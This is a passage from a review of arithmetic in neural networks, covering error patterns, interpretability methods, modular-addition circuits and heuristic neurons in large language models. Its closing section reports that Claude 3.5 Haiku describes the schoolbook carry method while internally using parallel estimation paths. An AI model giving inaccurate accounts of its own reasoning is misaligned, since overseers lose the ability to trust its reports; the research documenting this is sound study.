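| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7% of them matched the right digit in being odd or even. Random errors would match 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits do. With this many errors, the difference is very strong evidence of a pattern. Dropped carries would not produce it. In schoolbook multiplication, the carry from the ones into the tens can be anything up to 8, and leaving out an odd carry switches the tens digit between odd and even. With random digits, about 55% of the nonzero carries are odd, so errors from dropped carries would match only about 45% of the time, close to chance.

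Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. Its wrong answers were also close to the right ones, off by 1.1% on average. Together, these findings suggest that separate processes narrow down the answer, as in the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described. In the highest columns of the longest products, most errors were off by one, which looks more like a problem with carries.

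The noisy-carry model predicted the multiplication errors less well than a constant error rate would. The other model families showed no preference for digits of the correct parity. An error pattern is therefore evidence about a particular model doing a particular operation, and may not hold for language models in general.

Models may also give wrong answers because they misread the numbers. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, presented the same multiplications as numerals, words, images and speech. The models could read the numbers accurately in each form but still failed to multiply long ones exactly, so misreading was not the main obstacle.

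### Answers at once, after written steps and from code

An arithmetic score can come from three different kinds of system. A model that answers immediately must compute each token in a single pass through its layers. A model that writes out steps can store carries and partial results in the text and use them later. A model with a code tool only has to write a suitable program and copy the result, because ordinary software does the arithmetic.

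Bolton and colleagues' models, Mistral and Gemma were scored on answers they gave without reasoning first. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, the prompt asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for just the answer, but both models may have reasoned before replying, since they are able to and the paper does not give their reasoning settings.

A model can write out a correct procedure and still get the wrong answer. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, trained a language model with three billion weights to multiply a four- to six-digit number by a single digit and describe every step. After training on the separate steps, the model got 99% to 99.8% of them right, but after further training on whole multiplications, it got only 42.1% of those right.

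Independent errors cannot easily explain this gap. A five-digit number needs about 20 such steps, and at the measured error rates the model would get all of them right about 91% of the time. The model must have made more errors per step within a long calculation than on isolated steps, or it must have lost its place between steps. It often failed to finish its answer without further prompting, which points to the second explanation.

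Larger models do much better with written steps. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) informally tests models on seven multiplications, five times each. In an update dated 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30. A companion post, *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, shows models splitting a product into parts and adding the results, so the scores don't measure immediate answers.

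No model had passed the nine-digit test in May 2025, but the software had rounded the expected answer, so it would have marked an exact answer wrong. This makes the comparison with the perfect scores of 2026 unreliable. Those scores are also limited evidence that the models learned an algorithm. The test has only seven different problems, and most of the numbers have their digits in counting order, like 1234 × 5678, so some of the answers may have been in the training data.

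Language models can improve faster with written reasoning than without it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the length of task models can do without written reasoning grew about half as fast as the length of software task they can do with it. The report attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. A late-2026 model that multiplies nine-digit numbers correctly when it writes out the steps may still use a short-lookahead heuristic when it has to answer immediately.

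With a code tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided the steep decline that Bie and colleagues found in the other models. It usually calculated the sum with a short Python program. The remaining errors occurred when it did not use the tool or miscopied the result, so they are not evidence of how the model itself would add.

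## Reading the mechanism in small trained networks

Besides testing a network's answers, researchers can examine what happens inside it while it calculates. Small networks trained only on arithmetic are good subjects for this because researchers can run them on huge numbers of problems, alter any part of them, and see how the answers change.

### Probes, ablation and patching

Suppose we want to know whether a network works out the carry from the ones column into the tens. Let the *carry bit* be 1 if there is a carry and 0 if there isn't.

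We could start by training a probe to predict the carry bit from the network's internal activity on many sums. If the probe is right on new sums, the activity contains enough information to determine the carry, but the network may never have computed it. A linear probe multiplies each internal number by a weight and adds up the results. If the activity contains only the two ones digits, the probe can add them itself and check whether the total reaches 10. It can also detect a carry that has passed through several columns by giving each column ten times the weight of the one to its right. We should therefore train the same kind of probe on an untrained network and see how much worse it does.

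In an *ablation*, we switch off part of the network, for example by setting its activity to zero or to its average. If sums with a carry go wrong while other sums stay right, the network needs that part for carrying. If nothing changes, the part may be irrelevant, or another part may be able to do the same work.

In *activation patching*, we copy activity from one run of a network into another. For example, 42 + 35 = 77 has no carry, and 48 + 35 = 83 has one. We run the network on the first sum but replace the suspected carry bit with the one from the second. If we have found the carry bit, the answer should become 87, with a new tens digit and the old ones digit. We are unlikely to get 87 by accident, since it is wrong for both sums. As a control, we can copy the same activity from 41 + 35 = 76, which has no carry either. The answer should then stay at 77.

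| Method | Result we look for | What it shows | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The classifier predicts the carry on new sums | The information is present | Crediting the network with a calculation the probe did |
| Ablation | Only sums with carries go wrong | The part is needed | Overlooking parts that have a backup |
| Activation patching | 42 + 35 gives 87 | The network uses the quantity | Copying other information along with the carry |

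### Adding on a circle

The best-known mechanism found with these methods does modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each number from 0 to 112 was a single token, so the task had no digit columns or carries. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right too. Every answer can be checked, so the interesting question is how the network finds them.

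Nanda and colleagues found that it places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles, as one does when reading a clock. For a modulus P and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/P. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. It then combines them using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

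For example, to add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, we use the angles 300° and 90°. The first has cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and the second has cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and a sine of −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The correct answer, 1 o'clock, gets a score of 1, while its neighbours, 12 and 2, each get 0.866.

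With 113 numbers on one circle, the best wrong answer would score 99.8% as high as the right one, so a small error could change the result. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each circle orders the numbers differently, so neighbours on one are usually far apart on another. If all five count equally, the best wrong answer scores only about 52% as high as the right one. A position on such a circle is called a *Fourier feature*, and large language models have them too.

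Several tests support this account:

- The network's codes for the numbers contained only six of the 56 possible frequencies (values of k) in any strength, and later parts used five of them.
- The signals from which the network calculated its scores matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) closely. The formulas explained between 93% and 98% of their variation.
- For 433 of the 512 neurons, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity with a formula based on a single frequency. Accuracy didn't change, and the *loss*, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the right answers, rose by only 3%.
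- Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing all the others reduced it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than guessing.

The last two tests are the most convincing, because the researchers changed the network and the formula correctly predicted which changes would matter. The improvement after removing everything else also suggests that the leftover activity was noise rather than a second method.

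Nanda and colleagues also followed the network through training. In the first 1,400 rounds, it memorized its training pairs. Over the next 8,000, its answers to those pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies, but it still did badly on new pairs. It started to answer new pairs correctly only as the memorized answers faded, between about rounds 9,400 and 14,000. For thousands of rounds, the network therefore contained both a lookup table and a growing calculation, but the calculation could not be detected from its score on new pairs.

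### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can use the same circles to add in another way. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 with one whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight. They concluded that the ordinary transformer added angles, a method they called the *Clock*, and that the other used a method they called the *Pizza*.

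The Pizza method averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the midpoint.

| Sum modulo 12 | Angles of the numbers | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
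|---|---|---|---|
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 330° and 60° | 15° | 0.71 |
| 8 + 5 = 1 | 240° and 150° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30° and 210° | None | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 60° and 240° | None | 0 |

The last two rows show the weakness of the method. If the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. The score for an answer c reflects this:

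|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks as the two numbers get closer to being opposite each other.

The formula is an algorithm when the modulus is odd. With a modulus of 59, for example, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, so the right answer always gets the highest score if the calculation is precise enough. When the modulus is even, the formula is only a heuristic, because it fails on some pairs however many circles the network uses. For 1 + 7 modulo 12, it gives 8 and 2 the same score on every circle.

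Both networks add correctly, so Zhong and colleagues had to examine their internals to tell them apart. When they kept only one circle in the network with equal attention, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The ordinary transformer got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between the numbers. For the single circles of the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

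The equal-attention network gets exact answers by combining several unreliable calculations that fail on different pairs of inputs. Anyone who studied only one circle would have concluded that the network used a heuristic.

### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both methods are versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the *Chinese remainder theorem*. By this theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers without common factors, the remainders for those factors determine the remainder for the whole. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so if a sum leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, its remainder modulo 91 must be 10. We can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and combining the results.

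A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no such factors, but a network can do something similar with approximate information. Suppose the right answer to an addition modulo 13 is 4. A circle with the numbers in their usual order might narrow the answer to 3, 4 or 5. The circle with k = 5 places 4 between 9 and 12, so it might narrow the answer to 9, 4 or 12. Only 4 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbours an *approximate coset*, and the method the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

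They tested this idea on transformers of both kinds and on simpler networks without attention, with up to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron responded to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed this pattern. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks preferred frequencies that divide it.

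Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined the signals entering the neurons. In both networks, the signals for one frequency formed the same filled disc, as expected from averaging two points on a circle.

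This conclusion seems too strong, because the networks still differ in their neurons' outputs. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score depended on the difference between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Measurements by Nanda and colleagues also support this distinction. In a pure Pizza network, cos(w(a + b)) could explain only 8/π², or about 81%, of the variation in the signals used for scoring, but in their network it explained at least 93%.

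Whether the two networks run the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed a description we use. Both narrow the answer down on several circles and combine the results, but the Clock multiplies coordinates while the Pizza averages them and takes an absolute value. The general description is enough to rule out lookup, but we need the more detailed one to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

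A mechanism can also look disorderly because the researcher is describing it in the wrong terms. In networks that multiply modulo a prime, earlier studies had found a jumble of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple if we replace each number with an exponent. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, so the network can use the same kind of circle as for modular addition. Failing to find an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't have one.

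### Where small transformers carry

Numbers written in digits need carries, which modular addition avoids. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on three-digit sums with results below 1,000. The networks gave all three digits of the answer at once, and all six seeds reached perfect accuracy. Kruthoff divided column addition into four steps and found where the networks did each one:

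1. The first layer adds the two digits in each column.
2. The first layer also separates columns that sum to 10 or more from the rest, and treats sums of 9 as a special case.
3. Attention in the second layer determines which columns receive a carry.
4. The last block of neurons adds the carried 1.

The evidence for the fourth step is particularly clear. When Kruthoff switched off the last block, the networks still got about 90% or more of the digits right in columns that receive no carry, but between 86% and 100% of the digits in columns that do receive one came out exactly 1 too low. When an important attention head in the second layer was switched off, the networks still added a carry wherever one was needed, but often added one where none was needed.

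These networks had a working carry mechanism, but Kruthoff acknowledges that they had not learned an algorithm in the strict sense. They could not add six-digit numbers until they had seen at least a few longer sums in training. The three-digit task is also a poor test of long carries, because its results stay below 1,000. No carry has to pass through more than one propagating column, so an adder limited to a two-column window would get every sum right.

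Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, studied carries that travel through several columns, using 46 small transformers that added or subtracted numbers of 5 to 15 digits. The networks wrote the highest digit first, which makes carrying harder. An earlier one-layer network had been about 99% accurate but failed on these longer carries, giving 0901 instead of 1001 for 555 + 446.

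The researchers changed digits in the training data so that more columns summed to 9. In the networks trained on this data, they found a feature that marks each column as generating a carry, propagating one or doing neither, the same three labels as in Ladner and Fischer's method of addition. The networks also combine the labels of neighbouring columns until every carry is resolved.

Subtraction works much the same way. A column needs to borrow if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one and doesn't if it is larger. If the digits are equal, whether it needs to borrow depends on the columns to its right. The networks must also handle negative results, such as 325 − 329 = −004. They calculate each column's difference in both directions, then select one after computing the sign of the answer.

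Quirke and colleagues tested each network on a million problems. The table shows some of the results:

| Network | Digits | Wrong additions per million | Wrong subtractions per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, one layer | 5 | 12,621 | – |
| Addition, two layers | 5 | 0 | – |
| Addition, two layers | 13 | 1 | – |
| Addition, two layers | 14 | 199 | – |
| Subtraction, one seed | 6 | – | 2 |
| Subtraction, another seed | 6 | – | 3,889 |
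| Both operations | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Both operations | 13 | 399 | 4,164 |

Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million problems. This result tells us more about rare cases when the numbers are short. In random five-digit sums, a carry from the ones column passes through all four remaining columns about 45 times in a million. With 13-digit numbers, a carry passes through all twelve remaining columns less than once in a trillion sums, so a test of a million random problems will almost certainly miss this case unless the tester includes it deliberately.

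Quirke and colleagues used patching in four networks to change only the carry that decides a particular digit, and only that digit changed. When they copied activity from a sum with the same carry, nothing changed. This is good evidence that the networks use the resolved carry and don't merely contain information about it.

The researchers also tested whether the parts they had identified were enough to do the calculation. In a five-digit addition network, they left those 48 of the 152 parts unchanged and set the rest to their average activity. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, but it kept none when they used 48 randomly chosen parts instead. When they left the identified parts unchanged and gave the rest activity from different sums, the network kept 62%.

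The same test showed that ablating parts one at a time can miss some that matter. With only the selected parts active, a six-digit network for both operations kept about half of its accuracy on subtractions with a positive result. The researchers had missed a group of attention heads that pass on the borrow, because switching off any one of them made almost no difference. Restoring about ten missing parts brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%.

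Quirke and colleagues wrote the addition procedure as a program, which made no errors on a million sums. This result applies to the network only to the extent that the network follows the same procedure. The selected parts of the network lose 6% of its accuracy, so the description does not fully account for the network's accuracy. At least one network also used a heuristic. After reading only the first digit of the problem, it began to guess the sign of the answer, since a number that starts with 8 or 9 is likely to be the larger one. The networks are therefore best described as having a nearly exact procedure for numbers of a fixed length.

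### Two networks, one multiplication task

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares a network that learned to multiply two four-digit numbers with one of the same design that did not. Both had two layers and wrote the answer starting with the ones digit. The researchers trained the failing network only on problems and answers. It got about 81% of digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. They trained the successful network on worked solutions at first, then gradually removed the steps until only the problem and the answer remained. That network got all 1,000 test problems right.

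To multiply column by column, one needs a *running sum*, which consists of all the digit products for a column plus the incoming carry. For 12 × 34:

- In the ones, 2 × 4 = 8, so the digit is 8.
- In the tens, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1.
- In the hundreds, 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

Bai and colleagues trained linear probes to read the running sum from both networks, and the probes were much more accurate in the successful one. They also changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. In the failing network, some middle digits of the answer did not respond properly to input digits that should have affected them.

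In the successful network, attention in the first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at various earlier tokens. When the network writes an answer digit, the second layer collects the information about the products for that column. The network represents each digit mainly by whether it is odd or even and by its remainder after division by 5, which corresponds to one of five points on a circle. By the Chinese remainder theorem, these two facts determine the digit, since 10 = 2 × 5.

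The failing network first learned the two lowest digits of the answer and the highest one, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between. A larger network with 12 layers also failed. Bai and colleagues then trained the small network without worked solutions but with the added task of predicting the running sum for each column, and it reached 99% accuracy.

This experiment is strong evidence that the failing network had enough capacity but that ordinary training did not lead it to the right intermediate quantity. Wei argues that research on why transformers cannot multiply should instead start from what multiplication requires. The two views are compatible here, since Bai and colleagues fixed the problem by supplying a quantity that column multiplication requires.

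The evidence that the successful network uses the running sum is weaker, because it comes mainly from probes and attention patterns. A better test would be to change the running sum from 10 to 11 inside the network and see whether the digit changes from 0 to 1. A perfect score on 1,000 problems is also consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.3%, and all the problems used four-digit numbers.

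### When several explanations fit one network

All these studies assume that a good match between a network and a procedure tells us how the network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) challenge this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by showing that incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In binary addition, XOR gives the digit to write in a column without an incoming carry. There are several ways to compute it, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

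The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to examine every *circuit*, meaning a subset of its neurons and connections. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had more than 500 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers also started from two procedures for XOR and looked for places in the network that, when patched, behaved like the procedures' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both procedures.

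The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. It fell as the network had to learn more logical functions at once, but only up to about four functions. No network had just one interpretation of this kind.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, we need a mapping from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's intermediate values, such as a carry of 1. They prove that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, we can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

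Suppose a network adds correctly and has different internal activity for every addition problem. For any procedure, however strange, we can build a mapping that labels each pattern of activity with the intermediate values the procedure would have for that problem. When a patching test changes one of those values, the mapping can substitute another pattern that leads to the required answer. The network then passes every test, but only because the mapping has done the calculation.

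One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as a single direction in the network's activity. An accidental match is then much less likely. But no one has a general rule for how simple a mapping must be, and some real features need more than one direction (a position on a circle needs two).

Controls also help. If an equally flexible mapping also matches an untrained network or a wrong procedure, the original match means little. Quirke and colleagues used random selections of parts as a control, and these failed completely, which makes the success of the chosen parts more informative. Researchers can also fit a mapping on one set of problems and test its predictions on another.

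Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that explanations need not be unique as long as they let us predict and control a network's behavior. They also consider stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. They accept that their results come from toy networks, but argue that anyone who thinks this non-uniqueness disappears in larger ones should show why.

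We often don't need a unique explanation of how a network does arithmetic. The Clock and the Pizza are different accounts of how a network adds modulo 59, but with enough precision both give the right answer for every pair, so we can rule out a faulty rule without choosing between them. XOR is especially hard because it has only four possible inputs, and every correct procedure gives the same answers to all of them. Long addition offers many more ways to separate explanations. A window-limited adder and a complete carry mechanism might both fit a network's activity on ordinary sums, but they predict different answers to 372846 + 627154 and different effects from patching a carry at the far end.

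## Reading the mechanism in large language models

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text rather than from a set of practice sums. Researchers disagree about how these models compute a short sum when they answer without writing any steps. Some have found a collection of separate rules, while others, studying the same models or close relatives, have found a more orderly method that works with remainders or digits.

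### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied Llama3-8B, which has a single token for every number of up to three digits. The prompt "226 − 68 =" is therefore four tokens, and the model outputs the answer, 158, as a single token. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text. Blocks of neurons in the second half of the model then produce the answer there.

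To test whether this circuit is enough on its own, they set the rest of the model to its average activity. The circuit's *faithfulness* was 0.96, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and the model with every part averaged scores 0. Faithfulness measures how close the right answer's score comes to the highest score, not how many answers are right. If the right answer were 158 and 159 scored slightly higher, the circuit would answer wrongly but its faithfulness would barely fall. The test used only problems that the full model had answered correctly.

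The circuit needed about 200 neurons in each of these layers, roughly 1.5% of the total. Many of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result. The table shows how such patterns could lead to 158. The range in the first row comes from the real neuron described earlier, and the other rows illustrate the remainder and digit-pattern types.

| Pattern in the result | Answers that fit this pattern and those above it |
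|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| Leaves 3 after division by 5 | 153, 158, 163, 168, 173, 178 |
| Even | 158, 168, 178 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 158 |

The neurons make fitting answers more probable but do not strictly exclude the others.

A program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. It accepted a match if the problems that most activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic would pick out. Most of these neurons therefore have recognisable patterns, but they may not follow them exactly.

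Nikankin and colleagues then did two ablation experiments. In the first, they switched off all the neurons of a single heuristic type. Accuracy on problems to which that heuristic applied fell by an average of only 29 points, from 95%. In the second, they switched off, for each problem, neurons whose heuristics applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer with applicable heuristics reduced accuracy almost to zero.

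The researchers say the drop was only 29 points because neurons of a given type do not respond to every problem they should, and because several other types usually support the same answer. We would expect this from a bag of heuristics, but a method based on remainders could also survive the same damage. For example, the remainder after division by 10 already determines whether a number is even, so the method could often do without its odd-even neurons.

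They also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so the failures did not come from a shortage of heuristics. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. This could mean that the heuristics are unreliable, or that a more systematic calculation is too noisy.

### Numbers on a helix

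Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add two numbers between 0 and 99, and reached a different conclusion. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

They propose that these models represent a number a by its size and its position on four circles:

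a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each time a number increases by T, it goes once around the circle with period T. Its size and its position on one circle together trace a helix, so the full set of nine values is called a generalized helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, they ran it on one sum and replaced its activity for the first number with the activity the helix formula predicted for a different number. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, close to the 8.34 they got by copying the real activity. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect, so the result was not just due to the formula's flexibility.

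Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by the Clock method, which small networks had used for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

The appearance of the sum's helix is weaker evidence for the Clock than Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest. A model that represents all numbers as helices will probably represent the answer as one too, however it found it. Even a lookup table could output the helix for 95 given 36 and 59. Finding the multiplication of sines and cosines that the Clock requires would be better evidence, but they could not isolate this step. They accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. The sum's helix also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three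 models.

Their results for individual neurons are close to those of Nikankin and colleagues. In GPT-J, the inputs to the important neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron whose input has a period of 5 responds to a remainder after division by 5, which Nikankin and colleagues would class as a heuristic. The two papers disagree mainly about what many such neurons compute together.

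### Separate circuits for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that respond to the digits in one column, and found largely separate groups for the ones, tens and hundreds. This separation is surprising in a model such as Llama 3 8B, which receives 347 as a single token rather than as three digits.

They tested the groups by patching. The model calculates 347 + 231 = 578, but its ones neurons receive the activity they had during 261 + 512 = 773. If these neurons control only the last digit, the answer should become 573. The table shows how often patching a group produced exactly the expected answer, for additions without carries:

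| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Because the expected answers are wrong for both sums, the results are good evidence that the groups affect particular digits. But patching often failed, especially in the largest model, even though the researchers chose the best of seven selection thresholds for each group. Other parts of the model must also help determine the digits. The groups were also large, with about 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B belonging to one of them.

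In a further test, the patched ones digits came from 347 + 415 = 762, a sum with a carry. If the ones neurons also controlled the carry, 578 should have become 582. Instead, 572 gained much more probability than 582, which suggests that the model handles carries elsewhere. The evidence for orderly digit circuits is therefore strongest for the part of addition that doesn't involve carrying.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristic neurons may be parts of these circuits. For example, they found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group, and those are the results with a hundreds digit of 9. They also found a neuron for even results in the ones group. However, they examined only a small number of neurons for this comparison.

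### One addition module for numbers and months

Stronger evidence of a general method comes from questions that do not look like sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle of 12 and could have moved six places around it.

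The researchers showed this by copying activity between the two kinds of question. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of a month question into an ordinary addition, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Two month questions that both had the answer September could produce 9 in one case and 21 in the other, so the copied activity contained the sum rather than the month.

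The model also calculated some sums correctly and then failed to convert them into months. When it answered a question about months incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, patching still produced the correct sum (30 in this case) 63% of the time. A test of only the final answers would have counted these cases as failures of addition.

Most of the addition takes place in a group of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. The group divides into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same research by the interpretability company behind much of it, works through 6 + 8:

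- With period 2, the remainders 0 and 0 give 0.
- With period 5, the remainders 1 and 3 give 4.
- With period 10, the remainders 6 and 8 give 14, which leaves 4.

The only number below 20 that fits all three results and lies near the right size is 14. The longer periods supply the size.

Single neurons in these clusters can look like heuristics. One neuron with period 5 combines a signal for hours that are multiples of 5 with a signal for additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on. It covers only some combinations of remainders, but the neurons in the cluster add up to a signal that points to the right place on the circle.

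When Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 neurons, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they kept these neurons and switched off all the others in the layer, accuracy fell only to 86%. Most of the remaining errors occurred when both numbers were large, so the group probably lacks some neurons with long periods. Switching off just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity.

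The extra 100 in some patched answers also fits a remainder method. Two numbers have the same position on every circle if their difference is a multiple of every period. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same positions, and the model needs other information to distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds in questions about months, because the sums are always small.

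The researchers could also change the model's answers by moving its activity around the circles, but only by making the signals ten times stronger than normal. This suggests that the later layers also use other information. Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete. The researchers also did not find out how the model converts 14 to February. It is poor at explicit arithmetic modulo 12, so it may have learned the conversion for months separately rather than applying a general rule for remainders.

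### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether heuristic neurons also contribute when the same problem is presented in another form. They gave three Llama-3 models problems in symbols, in Python code and as short stories. Accuracy varied considerably with the form. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in stories.

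Even so, many of the most important neurons were the same in all three forms. For addition and subtraction, between 100 and 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to bring faithfulness close to that of the full model. The researchers then took problems that a model solved in one form but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. Copying about 50 shared neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

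Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit. But the patched neurons include late ones that directly raise the score of the right answer, so patching may have supplied a finished answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the model encodes answers the same way across the forms than that it calculates them the same way.

The neurons' roles were also less stable than their importance. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three forms, compared with 53.9% for addition alone. Many others kept some of their types, so the results are evidence of partial reuse.

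### What Claude does and what it describes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at the same time. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

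This method gives the correct sum if the estimate is less than 5 away from it, because the correct sum is then the nearest number with the right last digit. An estimate of 92 is close enough to give 95, but an estimate of 89 would give 85, the nearest number ending in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. But when they traced its answer to the same question in the same chat format, they found the two parallel paths there too. They explain that the model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic through a separate process. When a model answers at once, without written steps, its description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

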